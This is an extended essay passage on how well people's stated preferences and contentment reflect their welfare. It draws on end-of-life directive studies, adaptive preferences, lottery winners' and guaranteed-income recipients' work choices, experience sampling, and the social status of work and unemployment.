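In an *advance directive*, people state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide, so their present judgement is used in place of a later one. I.M. Matters (2012), a magazine for doctors, describes a patient who had said that she would forgo further treatment. When she became so weak that she spent all day in bed, her family expected her to say so again. Instead she told her doctors, "I want to keep trying." She was lucid, and medication did not explain the change.

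Her case would matter less if such changes were rare. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about end-of-life care more than once. In 17 of the 24 articles with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it, and people who had planned their care in advance changed less. Changes in health, which nine studies examined, had no consistent relationship with changes in preference. The reviewers could not combine the results into one estimate because the studies' methods differed so much.

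A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It examined 25 studies published after 2014, with a total of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point.

The reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change. Suppose a patient has a 15% chance of changing her answer each time doctors repeat a question. The chance that she changes it at least once is 15% if they ask twice, and about 62% if they ask seven times, the most in any of the 25 studies. Murali and colleagues did find more instability in studies that asked more often, though this finding rests on only 15 studies and they call it exploratory.

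Some of the changes may be slips or passing moods, like the reversals in the kidney-allocation experiment. Others seem to depend on whether patients understand their prognosis. Three of the four studies that tested for this link found it, and one found that patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. Such patients may have wanted a good chance of recovery all along and been wrong about whether treatment offered it.

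*Projection bias* may also distort what people write in advance. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review of studies, found that most older people with several illnesses were willing to have treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation in their existing state of health, but fewer were willing when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent on others. People may have underestimated how much they would still want to live, or sensibly judged that treatment would help them less. Finding out would require asking the same people again once they are in that state.

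### The fox and the grapes

Even if the patients' reports are accurate, their contentment does not settle how good their condition is. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that a government that measured welfare only by mood might treat a rise in paraplegia as no loss. They think people also value meaning and capabilities, including capabilities they never use.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster examined a different reason for caution. In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the fox out of the vineyard does him no harm, because he no longer wants the grapes. Elster thought this showed a problem with counting wants without asking where they came from. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, one that has adjusted to his options. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to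 want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox's wants change without his noticing.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He described a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen argued that people deprived for a long time learn to expect little and take pleasure in small mercies, so he did not take the widows' answers as evidence of better health. He also argued that a policy guided by such people's satisfaction would neglect those with the least.

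In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not been angry about this, or thought of their conditions as unhealthy, until they learned more through a government programme. Nussbaum proposed a list of capabilities, including bodily health and play, that everyone should have whether or not they ask for them. World B would fall short of that standard if its people had no time to play, however cheerful they were.

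In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that being disabled is a way of being different and does not by itself make a person worse off, though it can deprive someone of particular goods and society can make it much harder. Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are. If a critic answers that they have merely adapted, Barnes asks how the critic knows there was something bad to adapt to. People do not usually dismiss a gay man who is glad to be gay by saying he has adapted, even if he lives in a hostile town. They dismiss the disabled person because they have already decided that disability is bad, which was the point in dispute.

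This reply is strong when the only evidence of harm is that other people would hate to live that way. The dialysis study strengthens it, because the healthy participants' forecasts were badly wrong. The reply is much weaker for the widows and the malnourished women, because a doctor could measure their weight and illnesses without asking how they felt.

The nurse can divide her doubts about World B in the same way. If its people sleep four hours a night and die at fifty, their way of life harms them even if they are content. But if they are healthy and free to leave, and her only evidence against the life is that she would hate it, she has little basis for saying they have adapted to something bad.

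### Learning or resignation

Contented people in World B might have discovered something good about long hours, or they might have stopped wanting what they could not have. Elster suggested looking at what happens when the old options return. Suppose the nurse comes to prefer World B over twenty years there, then returns to a 45-hour week. If she soon enjoys free evenings as much as she used to, her preference had followed her circumstances. If she keeps missing the longer days, she more likely discovered something good about them.

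The check can go wrong in both directions. She might miss the long days because she has lost the ability to follow a string quartet or sit still, not because she has learned anything. Or she might make a real discovery about World B, then forget it after a year at home.

Colostomies come close to providing this test, because some are permanent and others are reversible. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients with each kind for six months, starting a week after the operation. Those with a permanent colostomy adapted, but those who might have it reversed did not. Both groups had the same time to learn what living with a colostomy is like, so knowledge of the condition does not easily explain the difference. Surgeons do not assign the two kinds at random, and the groups' illnesses may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the fable of the fox.

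Resignation of this kind can still be good for people. The patients with permanent colostomies did feel better, and reviving a hope that could not come true would not help them. But their contentment is poor evidence that life with a colostomy is as good as life without one. The patients who told Loewenstein and Ubel that they would give up months of life to be rid of theirs evidently thought it was worse.

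Asking contented people what they found out also helps. A dialysis patient might say that she can read during treatment and do most of what she used to do between sessions. A healthy person can check that and correct her own forecast. If the patient can say only that she has stopped expecting much, a healthy person learns little from her about whether the life is good. Barnes would rightly add that disabled people should not be the only ones asked to justify their contentment, so the nurse should ask herself the same question. She may be content with her 45 hours because she has learned that they suit her, or because her hospital never offered her fewer.

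### Margo's directive

In 1991 a medical student named Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump from day to day, and she kept painting the same picture. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she contracted after becoming demented. He asked what doctors should do if she then developed pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

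Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguished *experiential interests*, in having pleasant experiences, from *critical interests*, in making a success of one's life as a whole. Margo enjoys her sandwiches and her painting, but she can no longer form a view about how she should live. She had such a view when she signed the directive, so Dworkin thought that respecting her autonomy meant respecting that view. He thought that overruling it for the sake of her present pleasure would be a failure of compassion towards the whole person.

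Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied in 1995 that the woman who needs the antibiotics is the one the doctors are now treating. She argued that many people do not plan their lives as stories with a fitting end, though Dworkin's argument seems to assume they do. People who sign directives may know little about dementia, and once they have it they cannot reconsider their choice as a competent patient can. Dresser also drew on Parfit's view of personal identity. On that view, Margo may have so little psychological connection with the woman who signed the directive that it is unclear why that woman should decide for her.

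The dialysis study supports Dresser's point about ignorance. If healthy people get the moods of dialysis patients so wrong, they may well imagine dementia as constant misery. A directive based on that mistake deserves less weight when the patient turns out to be happy. But Dworkin's Margo could have known that she would be happy with dementia and still have thought it a bad end to her life. Findings about patients' moods would not undermine that reason. The nurse could similarly object to World A because she would not be needed there, even if she accepts that she would enjoy it.

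The bedridden patient who wanted to keep fighting is an easier case than Margo. She could remember her earlier wish and had changed her mind, so even Dworkin would let her new decision stand. Margo cannot weigh her directive, so her contentment is not a judgement about it. After twenty years in World B, the nurse would be more like the bedridden patient if she could still recall why she once wanted her evenings free and say what she now thought of those reasons. If long days or deliberate training had left her unable to understand those reasons, her approval of World B would be closer to Margo's contentment.

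## Field evidence on work and leisure: what people say, do and feel

Lottery winners are a closer stand-in for World A than people who are ill, because a big enough prize ends a person's need for a job without changing her health or abilities. In separate studies, researchers have asked workers what they would do with such a prize, tracked what winners did, and recorded how people feel from hour to hour, at work and away from it. The three kinds of evidence give rather different impressions of how much work matters to people.

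### If you won the lottery

The General Social Survey, a national survey run from the University of Chicago, asks Americans whether they would continue to work or stop if they got "enough money to live as comfortably as you would like" for the rest of their lives. Researchers use this *lottery question* to find out whether people want anything from work besides pay. A nurse who works only to pay the rent, for example, should say she would stop. Brookings reports that 70% said they would continue.

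Highhouse, Zickar and Yankelevich (2010), in *Would You Work If You Won the Lottery?*, traced Americans' answers over half a century. According to a blog post about their study, *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery?* (2011), about 80% said in 1955 that they would keep working, and about 72% said so around 1980. The share kept falling slowly until 1994 and has been about two-thirds since then. It may have slipped again after 2020, as the Freedonia Group (2022), a market-research firm, found fewer people saying they would continue, though it described the recent shifts in attitudes to work as small.

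People's answers can also change within a few years. When the polling company Gallup asked American workers in 2013 to imagine receiving $10 million, 31% said they would stop working, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Most Would Still Work After Winning Lottery* (2013). In three polls before the 2008-2009 recession, between 39% and 44% had said so. It seems unlikely that workers had grown so much fonder of their jobs in that time. Perhaps people who have just seen colleagues laid off are reluctant to say they would give up a job, even hypothetically. If so, the answers partly reflect how scarce jobs were at the time of the poll.

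The answers may also reflect what people think they ought to say. Lyons's *$10 Million Question* describes one of the earlier polls, in which 55% of all workers said they would continue working, compared with 62% of those who went to church every week. Those churchgoers may be more attached to their work, but they may also belong to communities that admire hard work, and telling an interviewer "I'd carry on" doesn't commit them to anything. Hanson's suspicion that people talk about distant futures partly to make a good impression applies here too, since hardly anyone who answers will ever have to act on their answer.

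Another fault of the question is that it offers only two answers, so "continue" covers both a nurse who would keep working 45 hours a week and one who would work only on Thursdays.

### What winners did

Arvey, Harpaz and Liao (2004), in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, surveyed actual lottery winners in Ohio and Iowa. Their letters reached 1,163 people, and 185 replied (16%). After they removed retired people and incomplete answers, 117 winners remained, with an average prize of $3.63 million. Of these 117, only 17 (14.5%) had stopped working, while 63% had stayed full time with the same employer. One of those who stayed, a 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million, wrote that the money would not affect his work habits.

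Some of these winners got as little as $23,000, which is too little to retire on. The gap between the 85% who carried on working and the two-thirds of people who say they would therefore doesn't show that people love their jobs more than they realise. The winners who carried on had won $2.59 million on average, and the group's overall average implies that the 17 who stopped had won nearly $10 million each on average. So winners in the position that the lottery question describes were a good deal more likely to quit than the 14.5% suggests. Earlier surveys by the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan point the same way but differ on the size of the effect. According to Arvey and colleagues, Kaplan found in 1978 that nearly 80% of people who won $1 million had quit, but in a 1985 study he found that only 11% of all winners had.

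Arvey's team also measured how central work was to each winner's life, using statements such as "Work should be considered central to life". Among winners of small prizes, this made no difference to who quit, presumably because they could not afford to. Among winners of big prizes, those who cared more about work were less likely to quit, as one would expect if money removes one reason for working and leaves the others. But the winners answered the questionnaire after their win, some of them a decade or more later, and people who had quit had a motive for saying that work never mattered much to them. The researchers found that people with bigger prizes did not value work less. With only 17 quitters in the sample, this check could easily have missed a change in values caused by quitting.

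Government records avoid the problems of low response rates and self-flattering memories. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) matched the records of about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64 to registers covering the whole population. People who buy more tickets win more and may differ in other ways, so the researchers compared players only within groups where luck alone decided the size of the prize. One group was made up of 1,509 people who each won exactly one prize of a certain type in the December 1990 draw.

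A prize of a million kronor, or about $140,000, lowered a winner's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the average. Most of the fall came from shorter hours. The fall was similar for men and women and for people with more and less education, and it stayed roughly constant for more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

That last finding is useful to the nurse. On average, winners neither kept cutting their hours nor drifted back to work, which suggests that free time didn't make them want ever more of it and that they didn't find it dull. Some winners may still have done one or the other, and cutting a few hours is only a mild test of how leisure changes a person.

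Cesarini and colleagues drew many of their Swedish winners from a type of savings account that awarded prizes instead of interest. About half of all Swedes had one in the late 1980s, so the common objection to such studies, that gamblers are unusual people, applies less here.

Americans respond more strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to compare lottery winners' earnings before and after the win. For every extra $100 of wealth, households earned about $2.30 less a year. The researchers also estimated that for each extra dollar of unearned income a household allots to a given year, its earnings fall by about 50 cents and its taxes by about 10 cents. The household ends up with about 60 cents more to spend, and has in effect spent the other 40 cents on free time. Richer households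 used more of the money to work less. In the quarter with the highest incomes before the win, annual earnings fell by $3.10 for every $100, compared with $1.30 in the lowest quarter.

Suppose the nurse is her household's only earner, makes $60,000 a year working 45 hours a week, and inherits $1 million after tax from her aunt. If she responded like the average American winner, her annual earnings would fall by $23,000, and at the same hourly pay she would work about 28 hours a week. If she responded like the average Swedish winner, her earnings would fall by $11,000 and she would work about 37 hours. These figures don't predict what she would do, because an average can combine people who quit with people who change nothing.

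Golosov and colleagues found that European estimates were clearly lower than their American ones even when they measured earnings and prizes in a comparable way, and they warn economists against using an estimate from one country in a model of another. People therefore take different amounts of extra leisure after the same windfall depending on where they live, perhaps because of taxes, holidays or what their neighbours do. World A differs from both Sweden and the United States much more than those countries differ from each other.

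*Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery* reports that winners in the Netherlands cut their hours but seldom left the labour force, and that young single people without children did most of the cutting. Winners in all these countries worked less, as John Maynard Keynes had predicted people would in a richer world, but most didn't cut back very much.

### A thousand dollars a month

A lottery prize usually arrives all at once, and people with low incomes may treat it differently from a regular payment. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, tested regular payments in parts of Texas and Illinois. Two non-profit organisations chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about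 $29,900, so the larger payment raised income by about 40%.

The people who received the money worked between one and two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. This is less than Golosov's 50 cents, which fits his finding that people with low incomes cut back less, though the two calculations differ.

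Participants also kept diaries of whole days on a phone app. Leisure grew more than any other use of the freed time. Participants spent no more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases. Participants also didn't see noticeably more of friends or family. The only change in who they spent time with was that they saw less of their boss, and that was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

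These results don't support the optimistic view that people in World A would fill their free time with study and good works. They also give little support to the fear that people would sink into idleness, since almost everyone who had a job kept working. But participants gained only about an hour and a third of free time a week, or 11 minutes a day, which is too little to test either view. The money was also not enough to live on and would stop after three years, so anyone who gave up a good job had to think about getting it back. Participants looked harder for work in the final year.

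Recipients were happier and more satisfied with life than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference had faded by the second, a pattern consistent with Loewenstein and Ubel's work. Vivalt's team contrast this with Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini's finding of lasting improvements in well-being among lottery winners. Perhaps winners stay happier because they keep the money. The first year of payments also fell during the pandemic, when extra cash may have been unusually welcome.

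The trial may even have led some recipients to see work as more important for individuals and for society. *New Research*, a web page that lists the project's papers, summarises what appears to be a companion study that found some evidence of this. The nurse might have guessed the opposite. If the finding holds up, less pressure to earn need not turn a person against work, at least over three years.

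Other American trials have given mixed results. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count at least 122 such programmes between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published results on employment, payments raised the share in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. Only four of those 30 paid 500 people or more, and small trials often miss a true effect or show one that isn't there, so the larger and longer Texas and Illinois trial deserves more weight than the average.

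### Work as people live it

Choices show what people prefer on the whole, but not what an afternoon on the ward feels like. To find that out, researchers use *experience sampling*, the method used in the dialysis study. They prompt people at random times and ask what they are doing as well as how they feel.

Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, followed 78 working adults in this way for a week. They counted a person as being in *flow*, a state of absorption, when she rated both the demands of her task and her skill at it as high. By this measure, the great majority of flow came at work. Yet people were more motivated during leisure than during work, whatever the quality of the experience, and at work they more often wished they were doing something else. Engeser and Baumann (2014) call this the "paradox of work".

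This may be less of a paradox than it seems, because people can feel one way during an experience and another way when they look back on it, without being mistaken either time. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses and a nurse spends forty minutes saving him. If prompted midway, she would report being fully stretched and highly skilled, and so would count as in flow. She might also say, truthfully, that she was not enjoying herself and would rather be at home. That evening she might call it the best part of her week. Engeser and Baumann note that people in flow may feel no joy at the time and often express it afterwards.

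A sceptic could add that the definition favours work. Employers give people demanding tasks they are trained for, while someone reading in the bath scores low on challenge however content she is. The study is therefore good evidence that jobs supply challenge, but weaker evidence that nothing else could. It also does not show why people at work wanted to be elsewhere. They may have disliked being told what to do, or they may have learned to think of work as something to escape, even while it absorbed them.

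A much larger study, Bryson and MacKerron's *Are You Happy While You Work?* (2013), measured happiness directly through a phone app called Mappiness, which collected more than a million responses from tens of thousands of people in Britain. Users could report 40 activities, and the researchers write in The Conversation that paid work ranked below every other activity except being sick in bed. Because they compared each person with herself at other times, the result can't be explained by unhappier people working more. The users were volunteers, not a random sample, so the exact ranking might differ in another group. In the journal version, *Are you happy while you work?*, the researchers add that how unhappy people were at work depended a good deal on where they worked, whether they were alone, and the time of day.

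This would be a strong argument for World A if moment-to-moment happiness were all that mattered. Bryson and MacKerron do not read their results that way. They point out that people with paid work are usually more satisfied with their lives overall, and that those who lose a job tend to become much less happy. A person can find most of her shifts unpleasant and still be glad to have the job.

Subtracting one hour's happiness from another's is also a problem because the two can depend on each other. The nurse enjoys a free evening partly because she has been on her feet all day. Surveys that prompt working people by phone measure their leisure when it is scarce, so they may overstate how much those people would enjoy the same hours in World A.

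Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, used two datasets covering 35,375 Americans and found lower well-being among people with very little free time and among those with a great deal. Mogilner, who now publishes as Cassie Holmes, told Well+Good, in *Is There a ‘Free-Time Sweet Spot’?*, that more free time went with greater happiness for people with less than two hours a day, and that extra time beyond five hours brought no further gain. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers as advising overworked people that giving up all obligations is not the answer.

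Someone in World A who sleeps eight hours and spends four on meals, chores and children would have 12 hours a day left, far more than the five hours. Someone in World B who works 11 hours, with the same sleep and chores, would have one. Taken literally, the study's results are unfavorable for both worlds.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. People with whole days free in today's United States include many who are ill, cannot find a job, or have lost a partner, and those troubles can cause both the free time and the unhappiness. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. Holmes also says that long stretches of free time become a problem when people don't spend them in ways they find worthwhile. The man in World A who builds boats from breakfast to supper has as much free time as anyone, but by her account he need not be unhappy. The thresholds of two and five hours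 describe how people use their time now, in a society that has prepared most of them for jobs.

### Why the answers differ

These results can seem inconsistent. Two-thirds of Americans say they would keep working even if they didn't need to, and most lottery winners do keep working, yet work ranks second to last among activities when people are prompted on their phones to report how they feel.

Much of the conflict disappears if we separate having a job from working the last few hours of it. The lottery question is about giving up work altogether. Actual winners and people in the cash trial could also cut their hours, and many did. The phone ratings are averaged over every hour, including the dull ones at the end of a shift. The nurse might value her first 20 hours a week highly, feel neutral about the next ten, and resent the last 15. She would then say she'd keep her job, but she would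 cut her week if she inherited money and report a poor mood at most of the prompts she got after lunch. None of these answers would be wrong, because her verdict that World A is empty would be about the first 20 hours and her daily complaints about the last 15.

The remaining disagreement between the measures is useful because each can expose a different mistake. The lottery question tests whether she has confused a means with an end. If she believes she works for the money but finds she would keep working without it, she wants something else from the job, though her answer doesn't show whether that is skill, company, usefulness or respect. The question is a poor test of how she imagines life without work, because she has to rely on what she imagines to answer it.

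Lottery winners' behavior is a better check on that picture, and it is harder to fake for an audience. An even better check would be to ask people the lottery question, wait for some of them to win, and compare their answers with what they did, but none of these studies did that. A winner's choice can also be a mistake. She may resign after a bad shift and regret it, or keep working because she fears boredom she would never have felt.

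Experience sampling tests claims about how a life feels. If the nurse says that days without work are flat, she could have her phone prompt her for a month to record how she feels, and see whether her days off really are flat. Neither this method nor any of the other measures can be used to decide whether a flat day on which she was needed is worth more than a cheerful one on which she wasn't. People who keep working after a win evidently care about something beyond the wage, but this doesn't show how much that thing is worth.

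### Everyone else still had a job

All these people gained or enjoyed free time in societies where most adults kept working. This limits what the nurse can learn from them about World A, which would change prices, wages and other people's behaviour together. Economists find it useful to hold those things constant, which is why Golosov and colleagues wanted changes in wealth that were specific to one person.

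The difference could make leisure look worse than it would be there. A winner who stops working is free on a Tuesday, but her friends are at work. The nurse's sick leave was miserable for much the same reason. In Sweden, even winners' spouses cut back on work less than the winners did, and counting the spouses raised the total response by only 23%.

It could also make work look more important than it would be in World A. A nurse who wins the lottery and keeps her job still has patients who need her and colleagues who would have to cover her shifts. Her decision to stay is good evidence that she cares about being useful, but little evidence that she would go to a hospital in World A, where machines already care for every patient. She might also stay because people respect a millionaire who still works nights and disapprove of one who is idle.

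Alaska comes a little closer to a test because the state pays nearly all its residents a yearly dividend. But Vivalt and colleagues put the payment at $1,606 in 2019, which is too little to live on, so Alaskans still live among people who need their jobs.

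## Social status and judgements about work

A nurse who keeps working nights after winning the lottery may do it for her patients or for her neighbours' respect, and we cannot tell which from her choice alone. Her verdict on World A raises the same doubt. The hypothesis is that people value having a job or free time partly for the standing it gives them in their own society. If another society ranks people differently, that part of their verdict does not apply there.

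Suppose again that the nurse rates a working life 8 and a leisured life 4. Three of the 8 points come from the respect that people in her town give nurses, and leisure would score 2 points more if nobody there looked down on people without jobs. In a society where nobody cares who has a job, working would score 5 and leisure 6. Her ratings may be right for her town, and she goes wrong only if she applies them to World A.

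Social standing can mean rank or acceptance. Nobody can move up in rank without somebody else moving down. Acceptance comes from meeting what people expect of everyone, such as having a job, and a whole society can have it at once. World A could free everybody from the shame of being jobless, but it could not raise everybody's rank, for example in cleverness.

### Having more than the neighbours

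A *positional good* is one whose worth to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) looked for such goods by asking people to choose between imaginary worlds. According to Harvard Magazine, their 12-question survey went to 257 staff, faculty members and students at the School of Public Health. In one world, a person has twice as much of something as everyone else, and in the other she has twice as much as in the first but less than everyone else. For income, the choice could be between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. When asked about income, 48% preferred the world where they earned less but ranked higher.

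People answered differently for other goods. *Mea Culpa*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias that summarises this research, reports that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least. Later surveys, including one by Carlsson and colleagues in 2007, also found that people care more about their relative position in income and cars than in working hours or holiday. Researchers agree less about who cares most about rank. Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of age, gender or income in 2005, but *Mea Culpa* also reports findings that women care more than men about relative income.

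*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* objects that the answers depend on how a survey is structured and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real rather than relative income. This is a good reason not to rely on the 48%, which came from people at one school at one university who knew they would not get the money. It is a weaker objection to the contrast between income and holidays, because the same people answered questions of the same form about both, and a fault in the form should have affected both answers.

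If income is more positional than free time, people may work longer than they would like to. Suppose a hospital offers the nurse and a colleague one extra shift a week each. The lost evening costs either of them 2 points, and the pay is worth 1 point for what it buys. Earning more than the other is worth 2 points, and earning less costs 2. The nurse's score is then:

| | Colleague refuses | Colleague accepts |
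|---|---|---|
| Nurse refuses | 0 | −2 |
| Nurse accepts | 1 | −1 |

The nurse scores one point more by accepting, whatever her colleague does. The same is true for her colleague, so both accept and score −1, although both would have scored 0 if they had declined. The economist Robert Frank has made this kind of argument about spending and working hours.

The nurse's 45-hour week is therefore poor evidence of what she would think of a society in which everyone works 30 hours. She might refuse to cut her own hours but still vote for a law that cut everyone's. The lottery studies cannot show this, because each win changed only one household's position.

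The argument also applies to World B. If the nurse imagines that long hours would put her ahead there, she is wrong, because everyone else has already accepted every extra shift too. The surveys give some support to Hanson's remark, quoted on Econlib, that poverty brings less of the pain of low status where most people are poor. But about half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents chose a higher income and a lower rank, so evidently many people care about their income itself as well as how it compares with others'.

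People in World A would still compare themselves with one another. Income might not matter there, but they could still envy each other's looks and intelligence, which were among the most positional goods in the survey. Keynes thought the wish to feel superior to others might have no limit. A nurse who now ranks well because of her job might rank badly in a society that admires good looks, which would give her a selfish but accurate reason to prefer her present life.

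### Admired for being busy

The hypothesis matters only if societies also differ in how they rank work and leisure. Silvia Bellezza and colleagues (2017) found that Americans gave higher status to a person who works long hours than to one with plenty of leisure, while Italians did the reverse. The researchers explain the American result by saying that people take busyness as a sign that someone is able, ambitious and in demand.

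The study shows that the same long hours can raise a person's standing in one rich country and lower it in another. It does not establish why the rankings differ, because the participants were judging strangers from short descriptions and the two countries differ in many ways. If an American nurse feels that the people of World A must be unimportant because they are never busy, an Italian nurse given the same facts might feel that they must be important.

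People also give hard workers moral approval, which is separate from social rank. Celniker and colleagues found that they do so even when the extra effort produces nothing more. Someone who takes longer and struggles more to make the same object can seem a better person than someone who makes it easily. The researchers see some sense in this, because a person who works hard for little gain may also be a reliable partner in other things.

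This complicates the nurse's low opinion of World A's idlers. If she dislikes idleness because it suggests that a person would let down a friend, she could have a reason to care about it in World A too, even though nobody there has to cover for idle people. She would need to check whether they do let down their friends, because staying in bed all morning in a world where machines do the work doesn't show that someone will leave work to others, as avoiding work does on her ward.

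The finding also gives her some reason for hope. If people admire effort that produces nothing, the man who builds boats nobody needs may earn his neighbours' respect by working hard. World A could then offer her the kind of respect she gets from nursing, though from different people and for a different activity.

### Out of work among others out of work

People who lose their jobs lose income, social contact and a daily routine as well as social status, so their unhappiness does not show how much the loss of status mattered. Economists have therefore compared unemployed people in places where unemployment carries more or less stigma.

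In *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, Clark (2003) used seven rounds of a British survey that followed the same people over time. He found that unemployed people had higher well-being when more people in their region or household were unemployed, or when their partner was. The pattern was much stronger for men. It remained when he allowed for lasting differences between individuals, so a tendency for cheerful people to live in certain regions does not explain it. *The externality cost of neighbour's at work* (2016) similarly reports that unemployment hurts much less in neighbourhoods where it is common.

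Clark thinks a job matters less to people's self-respect where fewer people have one. Having company may also help. If the nurse's partner were out of work too, they could spend weekdays together, and she might feel better even if she didn't care what anyone thought of her. Losing a job when a whole factory closes is also weaker evidence about a worker's abilities than being the only person dismissed. That explanation involves social standing, but it concerns what people infer about a worker's competence rather than whether they think she ought to have a job.

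The pattern is not universal. Across eight rounds of the European Social Survey, unemployed people were less satisfied relative to employed people when local unemployment was higher. That estimate allowed the effect of being unemployed to vary by region, which the usual method does not. The unemployment rate is a poor measure of the norm to work because a high rate may weaken the norm but also makes another job harder to find, and these have opposite effects on unemployed people's satisfaction.

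*The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being* (Stutzer and Lalive, 2003) uses a Swiss referendum to measure more directly how strongly people believed that everyone should live off their own income. In September 1997, Swiss citizens voted on whether to cut unemployment benefits by 1% to 3%. The sums were small, and much of the public argument was about whether unemployed people were work-shy. Nationally, 49.2% voted for the cut. The paper's measure is the share of voters in each community who supported it. Across cantons, that share correlated at 0.55 with the proportion of people in a separate survey who did not reject the statement that someone who doesn't live off their own income is useless.

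Unemployed people found jobs faster where the norm was stronger. A norm one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between communities, went with about 11 fewer days out of work, compared with a median of 140. The effect was smaller in larger towns, where it is easier to avoid the neighbours, and among people whose mother tongue was not the local language. Both patterns suggest that what other people say and do contributes to the effect.

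Faster job-finding could also mean that neighbours in those communities pass on more news of vacancies, but in that case unemployed people there should not be unhappier. Stutzer and Lalive checked this using a survey of more than 6,000 residents. Being unemployed lowered a person's chance of rating her life 9 or 10 out of 10 by about 35 percentage points. Where the norm was one standard deviation stronger, an unemployed person's chance was 17 to 20 points lower. Employed people, if anything, were slightly more satisfied where the norm was stronger. After Stutzer and Lalive controlled for the vote, local unemployment no longer helped to explain how unemployed people felt. This supports Clark's idea but casts doubt on his measure of it.

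The well-being figures come from interviews between 1992 and 1994, before the vote, and compare different people in different places. Stutzer and Lalive admit that they cannot rule out an effect of people's own beliefs about work, as opposed to pressure from others. Also, if unemployed people in strict communities take jobs sooner, as they found, those who are still unemployed may be the ones with the worst health or the fewest skills, and may be unhappy for those reasons. Statistical controls probably correct for only some of this.

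### Retiring from unemployment

A study that followed people through a change in what society expected of them would avoid many of these difficulties. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) uses retirement as such a change. When a German who has been out of work for three years starts to draw a pension, she still has no job, but she is now a pensioner, and nobody expects pensioners to work.

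The idea comes from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who divided a person's utility into an ordinary part and an identity part:

*U* = *u*(consumption, leisure) + *I*(social category, employment)

The identity part, *I*, is high when a person does what people expect of someone in her category. An unemployed person of working age does not meet these expectations, but a worker or a pensioner does. When an unemployed person retires, her consumption and leisure hardly change, so any large change in her satisfaction should come from *I*. When a worker retires, her daily life changes a great deal, but *I* should stay the same.

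In an earlier version of the study, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) reported the average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, of 2,115 people who retired from a job and 696 who retired from long-term unemployment.

| | Last interview before retirement | First interview after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Retired from a job | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Retired from long-term unemployment | 6.12 | 6.47 |

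The poster for the published version of *Changing Identity* covers 1,603 people who retired from jobs and 711 who retired from unemployment. It reports an extra gain of 0.18 to 0.35 points for the unemployed, depending on what else the calculation includes.

Choosing a good moment to retire does not easily explain the gain, since many of the unemployed had no choice. People on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. In the poster, the gain was even larger among people whose retirement was caused by something outside their control. Relief at no longer having to apply for jobs is also an unlikely explanation. The earlier version accounted for job searches in its calculations, and for much of the period a special rule let unemployed people over 58 claim benefits without looking for work.

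Money is a more serious alternative explanation. The household incomes of unemployed people rose by about 6% on average when they retired. Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for this change, but a pension is also more secure than an unemployment benefit, because officials can't stop it if the recipient turns down a job. People might therefore worry less once they retire, even on the same income.

Hope is another possible explanation, and Hetschko and colleagues partly accept it. They remark that the hope of returning to work keeps unemployed people unhappy, and that they recover only when it fades. The colostomy patients likewise adapted only when their condition was permanent. A retired person may feel better because other people have stopped expecting her to work, or because she has stopped expecting it of herself. Retirement changes both at once, so the study cannot separate their effects.

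The difference between men and women is limited evidence for the norm. In the earlier version, men with no previous spell of unemployment gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from jobs, while the figure for women was only 0.03. This fits the norm if Germans of that generation expected men, above all, to have jobs. But women who had been unemployed earlier in their lives gained 0.36 points, so sex alone doesn't explain the pattern.

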